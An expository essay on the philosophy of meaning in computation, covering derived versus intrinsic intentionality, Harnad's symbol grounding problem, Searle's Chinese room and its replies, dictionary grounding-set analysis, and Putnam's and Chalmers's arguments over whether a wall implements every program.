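# Assigned and experienced meaning: what it takes for internal symbols to mean something

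## What it is for a symbol to mean something

When someone enters "2+2=" on a pocket calculator, it shows "4", and people take that mark to be about a number. The calculator consists of circuits whose voltages change in a regular order, and it contains no numbers. A central problem in the philosophy of mind and language is how a mark, a word or a brain state can be about something else. Computers make the problem especially clear because people can read their symbols as being about cats, numbers or chess, while the machine's operations depend only on the symbols' physical form.

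In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), John Searle, the American philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, distinguishes a person's addition from a calculator's. He writes that a person who adds two and two is really adding, regardless of how anyone else interprets it. In a calculator, only the changes of electrical state are real in that way, and they count as adding because some conscious being can interpret them so. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a post on the blog New Savanna that quotes the passage, objects that this comes close to a quibble about words. What people agree to call the circuits' activity will not settle whether circuits of that kind could ever amount to intelligence.

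The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, looked at the same sort of machine and put the weight elsewhere. Addition relates numbers, and no machine has numbers for its physical states. What a machine can have is a dependable causal connection between button presses and displays. Call that connection g, so that g(x) is the display that follows the sequence of presses x. The machine adds if there exists an interpretation I, a scheme that pairs presses and displays with numbers, such that

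g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Let x be "2+2=". The interpretation pairs x with the numbers two and two, whose sum is four. The machine goes from x to the display "4", which the interpretation pairs with four. Adding the numbers and interpreting the display give the same result, as they do for every other sum within the machine's range. On Cummins's account, the display needs nothing further to represent four in the machine. Even its shape doesn't matter. Suppose the factory crosses some wires, so that "2+2=" and "1+3=" both bring up "7". A buyer's complaint that the display is scrambled makes sense only if the display state has a meaning within the system apart from what a "7" conventionally means to readers. Cummins limits the claim to the kind of representation that explains how machines calculate, and treats the aboutness of thoughts as a different thing.

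Searle and Cummins could agree about the wiring and about whether the display has a good interpretation. But Searle holds that the electrical changes are a computation only relative to a conscious interpreter, while Cummins holds that it is enough for the mapping to exist.

### Symbol systems

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a paper of 1990, drew on the founders of the theory of computation and on later cognitive scientists for an exact definition of the systems at issue. A symbol system has eight features:

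1. It has a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves physical tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes and never to their meanings.
5. The manipulation consists in combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic, with no smaller tokens as parts.
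7. Other tokens are strings composed of atomic ones.
8. The whole is semantically interpretable: one can systematically assign meanings to the tokens, the strings, the rules and every manipulation, actual or possible.

Arithmetic shows how these fit together. The atomic tokens can be "0", "s", "+" and a pair of brackets. Each numeral is "0" with a row of "s" in front of it, so "2" is written "ss0". Addition then takes three rules. The first replaces any "x + 0" with "x", the second replaces any "x + sy" with "s(x + y)", and the third drops brackets that enclose a finished numeral. Applying the second rule to "ss0 + ss0" gives "s(ss0 + s0)", and applying it again gives "s(s(ss0 + 0))". The first rule turns this into "s(s(ss0))", and the third reduces it to "ssss0".

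Someone who had never heard of numbers could carry out each step of a sum written with "0", "s" and "+" by matching shapes. Yet a reader who takes "0" as zero, "s" as "the number after" and "+" as plus will find that the result is true, and that the same reading works for any other sum. *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (Harnad, 1994) makes this point about how students learn formal mathematics. The teacher introduces "+" and "=" as undefined terms and never appeals to their meaning to justify a step, but the exercise would be a meaningless game if "+" did not match what people mean by adding. The shapes are arbitrary in that "=" neither resembles equality nor has any causal connection to it, and replacing every "s" with a star would not change the computation.

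Many systems that look rule-governed don't meet the definition. One can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70", but nothing inside it spells out the rule, and the rule has no parts there that could recombine into a different one. The thermostat behaves in accordance with a rule without following one. The same may well be true of a cheap calculator with addition built into its circuits, while a calculator that runs a stored program may well follow rules. This difference hardly matters for the meaning of the "4", since the operations in both calculators respond to physical form.

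The eighth feature is also harder to satisfy than it looks. In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) imagined a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷" and "71÷92×". They are gibberish at face value, so Haugeland tried reading them as a code. If "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight, the first string becomes the well-formed but false equation 9 ÷ 9 = 8. On another key, "=" stands for one, "5" for "plus", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for two. The first string then becomes 1 + 1 = 2, and the second, using the rest of that key, becomes 9 = 27 ÷ 3. The machine's fifteen marks allow more than a trillion such keys, most of which produce nonsense.

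The successful key also lets us predict marks. A string that begins "7401" decodes as "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be "×", which stands for three. Nobody could have predicted that from the marks alone. Haugeland concluded that this reading captures a real relation between the marks and the numbers, but granted that the marks in themselves favour no reading over any other. These claims are compatible because a reading can be far from arbitrary and still come from outside the system, so finding one does not settle the argument.

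### Derived and intrinsic meaning

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*. The term has no special link with doing things on purpose. An intention to buy milk has intentionality, and so does a memory of last summer. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of a personal name, a line on a street map and the needle of a car's fuel gauge. The name "Zeus" also has intentionality, even though there is no Zeus, because it purports to be about someone.

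The *semantic content* of a state or symbol is what it is about, which allows it to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining, and the weather makes it true or false. Two symbols can pick out the same things and still differ in content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. Similarly, "4" and "2+2" pick out the same number but present it differently, so an account of what the calculator's display means has to do more than match marks with numbers.

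The sentences in a book can be about battles or marriages even though the book has no mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, the natural explanation is that the sentences are about these things only because the writer and readers interpret them. This is *derived meaning*, which a thing has only because someone uses it or reads it in a certain way. *Intrinsic meaning*, or original intentionality, is meaning that a state has without depending on an outside interpreter. The usual example is a thought. If someone on a train suddenly thinks that the oven is still on, that thought is about the oven without anyone else having to interpret it. Harnad applied the contrast to computers, arguing that the meanings of a symbol system's tokens, like those of a book, are parasitic on the meanings in people's heads.

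According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced the supposedly original kind. This report therefore uses "intrinsic meaning" as a name for the disputed property, without assuming that anything has it.

*Grounding* is a connection between a symbol and what it is about that does not depend on an outside interpreter. A child who hears the word "kettle" and can go into the kitchen and point to the kettle has grounded the word, because the child's own ability to tell kettles from pans connects the word to kettles. A fuel gauge also has a causal connection to the fuel in the tank, since the needle sinks as the tank empties whether or not anyone is looking. Philosophers disagree about how much such a connection contributes to meaning. Harnad thought causation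 alone was not enough. An image in a camera is causally connected to the horse in front of the lens, but on his view it means "horse" only to someone who interprets it.

Finally, a state involves *experience* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a toothache. Harnad calls this "feeling". He asks the reader to compare two systems that both avoid tissue damage, only one of which feels pain in doing so. We could assign any causal role we give the pain to the underlying physical process instead. If that is right, a complete description of what a system does leaves open whether it feels anything.

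### Two uses of "interpretability"

Harnad defines semantic interpretability as a property that a system has if some reading of it makes sense throughout. People may need to find that reading to prove that the system has the property, but Harnad adds that the system would have it even if no one ever found the reading.

In machine learning, interpretability research is the attempt to work out what a neural network's inner states stand for. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody decides in advance what each inner state will stand for. Researchers record these states over many inputs, propose labels for them (such as "active when the text is in French"), and may test a label by altering the state and watching what happens to the output. Because people assign the labels, they may miss a consistent reading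 that exists, or attach plausible labels to a network that has no consistent reading.

Harnad held in 1990 that neural networks were not symbol systems. One could interpret their inner states individually, as one can with almost anything, but their patterns of connection did not decompose and recombine according to a syntax that one could interpret systematically. The networks of the time had hardly gone beyond toy tasks, and his conclusion may not hold for later ones. His distinction between interpreting single states and interpreting a whole system still applies. Semantic interpretability is a property of the whole system, and a system can lack it no matter how many of its inner states have good labels.

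### Three questions about any system of symbols

Disputes about whether a machine's symbols mean anything tend to confuse three questions. Is there a consistent way to interpret the symbols? Does anything besides whoever interprets them make one interpretation correct? Does the machine itself understand or experience what its symbols mean?

For the calculator, the answer to the first question is plainly yes, but that doesn't settle the other two. Searle answers no to the second, because he thinks that without an interpreter there are only electrical changes. Cummins disagrees, because he thinks it is enough that the machine's causal behaviour matches the plus function.

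Most people would immediately answer no to the third question. Dretske (1986) supported this answer in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, arguing that symbols amount to information only if they have some relevance for the entity that manipulates them, so computers do not handle numerical information in the true sense. Larry Hauser disagreed in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, arguing that calculating is a form of thinking and that the intuition against thinking calculators depends on theoretical assumptions. He answered the objection that real calculating requires experience by saying that nobody can establish how far experience extends beyond their own case. This makes it hard to prove that a calculator has no experience, but it is not evidence that it has any.

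The second and third questions can also have different answers. Harnad proposed in 1990 that the right behavioural abilities would determine what a system's symbols mean without an interpreter, but conceded in the same paper that this would not guarantee subjective meaning.

There are four competing accounts of where meaning comes from. Interpretationists say that a state has a certain content if the best interpretation of the system assigns it that content. Defenders of teleosemantics say that content depends on the state's function, the job for which evolution or learning selected it. Harnad (1990) proposed that symbols get their meaning from a connection to the world, through the system's own capacity to pick out the things they name. Phenomenal intentionality theorists say that experience constitutes some aboutness and is at least part of the source of all the rest.

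## Symbols without understanding in the Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The four accounts disagree about what a symbol system needs for its symbols to mean anything. In 1980 Searle used a thought experiment to argue that symbols and rules alone are not enough. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank, a researcher at Yale whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one such story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a store of information about what normally happens in restaurants.

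In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) objected to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the stories and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to using such programs as tools for testing ideas about the mind.

### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and might not be able to tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He also has rules in English for matching symbols in different batches by shape alone, and for passing certain symbols out of the room in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he passes out "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle supposes that the rules are so good, and he follows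 them so well, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well.

The English stories serve as a control. To an outside observer, Searle performs equally well in both languages, but he understands only the English. Because he does everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

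The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Strong AI needs line 1 to cover any system at all. A program is a set of formal steps, and the same steps can run on very different materials. Searle's examples are a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, water pipes, wind machines and English speakers. If the program alone produces understanding, the material can't matter, so a man following a rulebook must understand if a silicon chip running the same program does. Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, calls this feature "teleportability", meaning that once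 someone finds the right program for a mental state, everything that runs the program must be in that state. He thinks this was part of the view's appeal. People have trouble seeing how a toothache could be the same thing as activity in a brain, and the independence of software from hardware seemed to explain why.

Teleportability also made Searle's argument possible. Normally nobody can be certain whether another thing has a mind, because the only sure way to find out is to be that thing. But Searle can run the program himself and report what happens. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

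Searle can report that he is unable to translate the story or pick out the word for "hamburger". He therefore lacks some abilities, but he can answer any question about the story in Chinese. Someone who thinks that understanding consists of abilities could reply that he understands Chinese in part, or in an odd way. To support line 2, Searle has to rely on knowing what it is like to understand English and on finding nothing like it in the Chinese case. Harnad (2001) says openly in *What's Wrong and Right About Searle's Chinese Room Argument* that the force of the argument depends "completely on understanding's being a conscious mental state", one whose presence or absence a person can truthfully report.

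People who reject that link between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program creates understanding but not consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If so, Searle's failure to notice any understanding is weak evidence that there is none. English speakers apply grammar rules that they couldn't state, and they still know English. Harnad replies that only conscious minds have unconscious mental processes, and that anything else that happens unconsciously is as mindless as what happens in a teacup. But the man in the room has a conscious mind, so this principle alone doesn't rule out that he understands Chinese unconsciously.

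Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for thinking, which is a narrower claim than many people take it to be. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He compared running a program to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which doesn't get anyone wet. The comparison supports his conclusion only if understanding is more like rain than like addition, since a good enough simulation of adding seems to produce the actual sum.

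### Looking for someone else who understands

The most common objection is the systems reply. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. He is like a computer's central processor, which nobody would expect to understand the stories on its own.

Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle reasons that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

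That inference is invalid, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. On his account, modules in the brain solve tensor equations that most fielders couldn't solve on paper. The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point about awareness in *Block's Reply*. He imagines someone who runs the Chinese program during working hours, asks English speakers in Chinese to speak Chinese, and is baffled by the language again at five o'clock. In this example, two systems share one body. Searle treats the man's unawareness of the Chinese system's thoughts as a sign that the system has none, but in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of another.

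Searle considered the possibility of two subsystems in one man and thought it hopeless. In his description, the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that if having the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison as it stands, because nobody has shown how to interpret digestion as a conversation about restaurants. Searle's remark about the two subsystems is more serious, but it describes the Chinese subsystem the way someone who already agreed with him would.

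Another objection, the virtual-mind reply, is that running the Chinese program produces a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system he belongs to, and that only this new mind understands Chinese. A character in a video game is a similar virtual agent. The running program produces it, and it has abilities and a personality that the console doesn't have. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed a version of this reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

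The philosopher David Cole later argued that any mind in the Chinese room would be separate from Searle's. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast, because they come from the program and its data. One program might also answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language and each speaker denying any knowledge of the other's language. A single mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so Cole infers that if there are any minds here, neither speaker's is the mind of whoever runs the program.

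Cole concludes only that if running the program creates understanding, the understanding isn't Searle's. Searle's failure to understand therefore leaves open whether running the program creates understanding, and Cole's argument doesn't show that anybody does understand.

### The exchange of 1992

In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992), Harnad, Block and the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Donald Perlis debated electronically whether a virtual mind would be a real one.

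Perlis argued that Searle hadn't disproved the computational thesis that the mind is a program, though he did not claim that the thesis is true. As Perlis understood this thesis, a mind arises at a high level from lower-level steps that are not themselves mental. Searle put himself at the lower level, where the thesis implies that he would notice no understanding of Chinese. Perlis compared him to someone who plays brilliant chess by following rules about patterns of dots and commands to a motor, without knowing that it is a game. When Searle adds that nobody else in the room understands Chinese, he is denying the thesis without giving a reason, and Perlis called this begging the question.

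Harnad agreed that Searle had no proof. It is logically possible that memorising the rules would give the man a second mind to which he had no access, but it is also logically possible that a stone understands Chinese, and people reasonably conclude that it doesn't. Harnad thought that a plausible thesis had turned out to have an implausible consequence, which counted against it. He also thought that Perlis had missed something the room added. Before Searle, people could suppose whatever they liked about a computer that conversed well, because nobody could contradict them. In the room, a man runs the program and can say whether he understands Chinese. Harnad held that any unconscious understanding in the man must be at least potentially conscious, and he saw no reason to think that memorised squiggles could ever become so. He even denied that Perlis's rule-follower plays chess, because chess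 needs a player and here there are only symbols that someone can interpret as chess.

Searle's testimony is strong evidence against the version of strong AI in line 1, on which whatever runs the program comes to understand. It is much weaker evidence against Perlis's version, because the man in the room can testify only for himself. Against that version, Harnad has to argue that a second mind seems unlikely, and Perlis thought that people who find it unlikely disbelieved the thesis from the start.

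Hayes also thought the argument failed, but his reason was that the man doesn't run the program at all. The man is like a programmer who checks code by working through it with pencil and paper. The code doesn't cause the programmer's steps as it causes changes in a machine's circuits, and the programmer can stop at any time. Hayes thought computers matter because their behaviour depends systematically on what their symbols mean, even though they are purely physical mechanisms. Putting a thinking person into the mechanism assumes what the mechanism should explain. If a new word processor could correct grammar only when Searle carried out its instructions, nobody would accept it as a normal working program. Hayes allowed that Searle might somehow absorb the rules so deeply that the program really did run on his brain. But he expected that the program would then take over Searle's body and attention,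 much as a rival personality would, so that Searle could no longer calmly report in English that he didn't understand.

Block disagreed. He wrote that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that the rules control. If the man breaks off to say "Shut up" in English, that shows only that the program ran with a defect. Harnad agreed with Block, arguing that someone who does sums by rote runs the same program as a calculator that uses the same procedure, and that whether a thing runs a program shouldn't depend on whether it is thinking.

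Block and Harnad have the stronger argument here because of the test Hayes proposed. The test is whether anyone can give a complete physical account of how the steps come about, and Hayes said that nobody can yet do this for people.

Under Hayes's test, whether the man in the room is running the program depends on the state of neuroscience. If someone completed the physical account of the brain tomorrow, a man who had followed the rules for years would turn out to have been running the program all along. Hayes admitted that his notion was not yet exact. In *Harnad responds*, Harnad later conceded that a non-arbitrary criterion for running a program would require rethinking the Chinese room, but also much of the computational theory of mind, which relies on the looser notion.

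### The hall of mirrors

Harnad also argued that people believe in the virtual mind because they get lost in a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", hermeneutics being the practice of interpretation. Someone projects an interpretation onto a thing, such as the tea leaves in a cup, and when challenged to justify it, offers only more of the same interpretation.

Symbol systems make the illusion much stronger because, by definition, they must support a consistent reading. Suppose someone asks the Chinese room whether it likes hamburgers, and it answers, "Not since I got a burned one." Asked where that was, it names a restaurant. With each answer, the room seems more like a person with a past. But Harnad points out that the thought experiment assumes from the start that the answers will keep making sense, whether or not there is a mind, so they can't be evidence of one. He proposes writing the symbols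 in an unfamiliar code, so that they look like squiggles to us too, and restoring their meanings only as far as the system connects them with real objects.

This removes a reason for accepting the virtual-mind reply but doesn't refute the reply. Cole's questions about height and breakfast, for instance, can't show that somebody is answering, but his conditional conclusion may still be true. The point about probability holds only because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are fluent. With a real machine, fluent conversation could be evidence of a mind if mindless symbol manipulation were unlikely to produce it.

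Harnad also rejected the second mind because the known causes of multiple personality are things like early abuse, whereas memorising meaningless symbols, he wrote, causes boredom and perhaps a headache. Hayes answered that nobody could memorise a program of the required size, so there is no evidence about what would happen. The physicist Roger Penrose agreed with Harnad. He found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his consciousness. Harnad and Penrose were making judgments of plausibility, which a defender of virtual minds can consistently reject.

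### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad gives his own example of the problem, in which someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each string of unknown symbols the learner looks up leads only to more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. The example doesn't depend on anyone reporting that they don't understand.

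Learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese dictionary alone would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, since codebreakers and decipherers of ancient scripts do something very similar. Harnad attributes their success to already having a first language and knowing a good deal about the world. With Haugeland's arithmetic code, for example, people could recognise the right key because they already knew that one plus one is two. Similarly, a reader who found seven similar entries in the Chinese dictionary that referred to one another in a ring might use their knowledge of weeks, which is not in the dictionary, to guess that the entries were the days of the week.

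If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, the learner has no other words to match with the Chinese ones and no experience of weeks, or of anything else, on which to base a guess. The ring of seven entries then leads only from one unknown word to another. Harnad thinks that learning a first language from a dictionary alone is impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces the same task.

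A learner could master every link between the dictionary's entries and still be unable to say whether the ring of entries had to do with days or with musical notes. That learner would know less about the word for Monday than a Chinese speaker does, which counts against the view that a word's meaning is simply its place in the network of definitions.

### A dictionary as a graph

The circle doesn't have to be broken at every word. Here is a dictionary of eight words, in which the learner gets little words such as "when" and "not" for free:

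| Word | Definition | Words the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| fire | hot light | hot, light |
| hot | like fire | fire |
| light | from fire | fire |
| water | ice when hot | ice, hot |
| ice | water when not hot | water, hot |
| steam | water when very hot | water, hot |
| lamp | light without fire | light, fire |
| geyser | water with steam | water, steam |

We can turn this into a graph by drawing an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. Let V be the set of all eight words and U the set of words the learner already knows. A word is definable from U if every word in its definition is in U or is itself definable from U. U is a *grounding set* if U and the words definable from it together make up V.

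No definition uses "lamp" or "geyser", so we can remove them. Once "geyser" is gone, no remaining definition uses "steam", so we can remove it too. The five words left, "fire", "hot", "light", "water" and "ice", form the dictionary's *kernel*. They are enough to define all the others, but the learner can start with fewer.

The obstacles are the circuits, where the arrows lead from a word back to itself. The three circuits here are between "fire" and "hot", "fire" and "light", and "water" and "ice". A learner who knows no word on a circuit can't learn any of them from definitions alone, because each definition contains another unknown word from the same circuit. If the learner knows at least one word on every circuit, some unknown word always has a definition containing only known words, so the learner can continue until they know every word in the dictionary.

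The smallest grounding set therefore has two words. One word can't be enough, because the circuit of "fire" and "hot" shares no word with the circuit of "water" and "ice". "Fire" and "water" are enough. From "fire" the learner gets "hot" and "light", then "ice", "steam" and "lamp", and finally "geyser". "Fire" and "ice" would also work, but "hot" and "water" wouldn't, because "fire" and "light" would still depend on each other.

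### How few words are enough

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) carried out this analysis on four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*. They counted only content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
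|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |

Finding a smallest set is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every graph. The team computed exact answers for Cambridge and Longman. For the two larger dictionaries, they got almost optimal sets after several days of computation, so the true minimum may be slightly lower. Each dictionary has only one kernel, but it can have many smallest sets. The toy dictionary has two, and the real dictionaries have a huge number.

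The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries meant to define every word with a controlled vocabulary of about 2,000 words. The team found that the publishers hadn't kept to it, and that a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough. So all but 1 or 2 percent of the words in a dictionary could, in principle, get their meanings from other words.

In practice a learner would need more than 373 words. In the toy dictionary, "ice" and "steam" depend on the same two words, "water" and "hot", and their definitions differ only in "not" and "very". The graphs of the real dictionaries leave out word order, grammar and function words such as "not", all of which a learner needs to understand a definition. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also think people almost certainly don't learn one smallest set from experience first and then everything else from definitions. They expect people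 to keep mixing the two throughout their lives, but they insist that the first words can't come from definitions.

The team assumes that the first words get their meanings from the senses and from action, through a learned ability to tell the members of a category from everything else. They compared their results with data on how people use and learn words. Words in the kernel are on average more frequent than the rest and learned at a younger age, as you would expect if children begin with them. But the differences are not very large, and frequent words might be learned early for other reasons.

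The graph alone can't settle the question, because it contains only words and the links between them. A child who learns "fire" from seeing and feeling fires would break the circle of definitions at that word. As far as the graph goes, a machine would too if its designers had connected the word to a heat sensor.

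## A wall that can be read as running a program

Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) takes for granted that there is a fact about which program a computer is running. He questioned that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

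Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but nobody proposes making one out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. People do propose making computers out of pigeons, because on the textbook definition a computer is anything whose states someone can treat as 0s and 1s. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle said he took the Chinese room to show that symbols and rules aren't enough for meaning, and the wall to show that physics isn't enough for symbols and rules.

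The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given a much more detailed argument in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam had once championed computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes Putnam's book as his public repudiation of it. His theorem concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning any object exposed to outside influences, realises every finite automaton. If he is right, and if realising the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind.

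### Four minutes of a wall

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam's example runs for seven minutes, but four are enough to show the method. Let w1 be the physical state of a wall during the minute from 12:00, w2 its state during the next minute, and so on.

| Minute beginning | State of the wall | Alternating machine | Latching machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | w1 | A | A |
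| 12:01 | w2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | w3 | A | B |
| 12:03 | w4 | B | B |

If we define a physical state *a* as "w1 or w3" and a physical state *b* as "w2 or w4", the wall goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* over the four minutes, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B. The last column is for a different machine, which goes from A to B and stays there. We can match that machine too, without any change in what the wall does, by defining *a* as "w1" and *b* as "w2 or w3 or w4".

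The method works only if the wall is never in the same state twice. If w1 and w2 were the same, that one state would have to count as both A and B. Putnam argued that every ordinary object receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock, so its total physical state keeps changing.

A natural objection is that "w1 or w3" isn't a real state of the wall, just two unrelated conditions under one name. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, chose not to rely on this objection. He doubted that anyone could draw an adequate objective line between natural and unnatural states, and whether something has a mind ought to be objective.

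### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objected that the grouping records only what the wall happened to do. To run the alternating machine, the wall must go into state *b* whenever it is in state *a*, however it got there. If someone had opened a window at 12:01, the wall would have cooled slightly and gone into some state other than w2, and nothing in Putnam's construction makes that state part of *b*.

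To implement the machine, the wall must also follow the machine's rules for states it never reaches. If we add a third state C to the alternating machine, with the rule that A follows C, a machine that starts in A will never reach C, but the rule is still part of its description. We could match C to a wall state that never occurred, such as being red hot, but there is no reason to expect a red-hot wall to turn into w1 or w3. Chalmers concluded that Putnam had matched the wall to a *trace* of the machine, the series of states in a single run, and not to the machine itself.

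He then showed how little it takes to repair the argument. Suppose an object has a part that reliably passes through a series of different states, which Chalmers calls a clock, and a part that stays in whichever of many positions it is put, which he calls a dial. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial. We can then assign the states of the three-state machine like this:

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
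|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at position 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at position 2 | C | A | B | A |

An object whose dial is at 1 never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the object would have started in C and gone on to A, as the rule requires. With enough dial positions and a clock that keeps going, the same method works for every finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers thought most physical objects probably contain both a dial and a clock, so for these simple machines Putnam was very nearly right.

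Chalmers denied that this matters much for the mind, because a machine without input can only follow a fixed sequence, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently in different circumstances. WordStar also takes input. If the typist had pressed "q" instead of "p", a different letter would have appeared on the screen. A wall almost certainly has no states that would have changed to match.

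Putnam accepted that his theorem doesn't extend to automata with inputs and outputs, since a wall doesn't have the right ones. He argued instead that anything with the right outputs for every input realises every automaton that has those outputs. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers again objected that running a program also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and again found that a small addition, a memory that records all inputs, gets round the objection. For example, a simple device might print 0 whatever number it receives, while a program works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. With a dial and an input memory, the device runs the prime-testing program by this definition. Chalmers found this quite counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for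 automata of this type.

Chalmers responded by requiring more of the machine's states. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of parts, like the squares on a chessboard. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical object, and the rules must hold for every combination of parts. Cheating is still possible, but every part now has to carry a record of all the others. With three parts, the object triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers regarded even this imaginary case as a flaw in his definition and left it as an open problem.

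Searle had expected something like this. In 1990 he wrote that a tighter definition of computation, one that took account of the causal relations among a program's states, could probably rule out walls running WordStar. He thought this wouldn't help, because whether something counts as a symbol would still depend on an observer. Chalmers agreed that an observer can choose among descriptions, since most objects realise several simple automata. But once someone has chosen a description, physical facts determine whether the object fits it. The carburettor comparison seems to me to count against Searle here, because if running a program requires a particular causal organisation, then computers, like carburettors, have to meet a physical condition, although a very abstract one.

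More recent work states the requirement in terms of interventions. Someone can map a rock's states onto those of a mind, but *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that altering the rock would not have the effects that the corresponding alteration would have in the mind. How much this rules out depends on which mappings we allow. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a proof that, if any mapping is allowed, almost any neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. They accept such contrived matches as implementations, but don't expect them to explain much unless they help predict what the system will do in new cases.

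Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended only the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system goes through the trace of a program's run. Chalmers can grant this, since he holds that a trace is not enough. But his requirement has an odd consequence for anyone who thinks that computation produces experience, as a puzzle he mentions from the philosopher Tim Maudlin shows. Suppose we block an idle connection in a machine, one that would have mattered only if things had gone differently. By Chalmers's definition the machine is now running a different program, yet it is hard to believe that blocking an idle connection could end an experience. The puzzle is a real difficulty for computational theories of experience, but it doesn't support the claim that the wall is running WordStar.

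### Bagels and arithmetic

Harnad also wanted to exclude the wall from counting as a computer. In his reply to Eric Dietrich, he pointed out that if furnaces and planets are computers, we learn nothing about what is special about thinking by calling the brain a computer.

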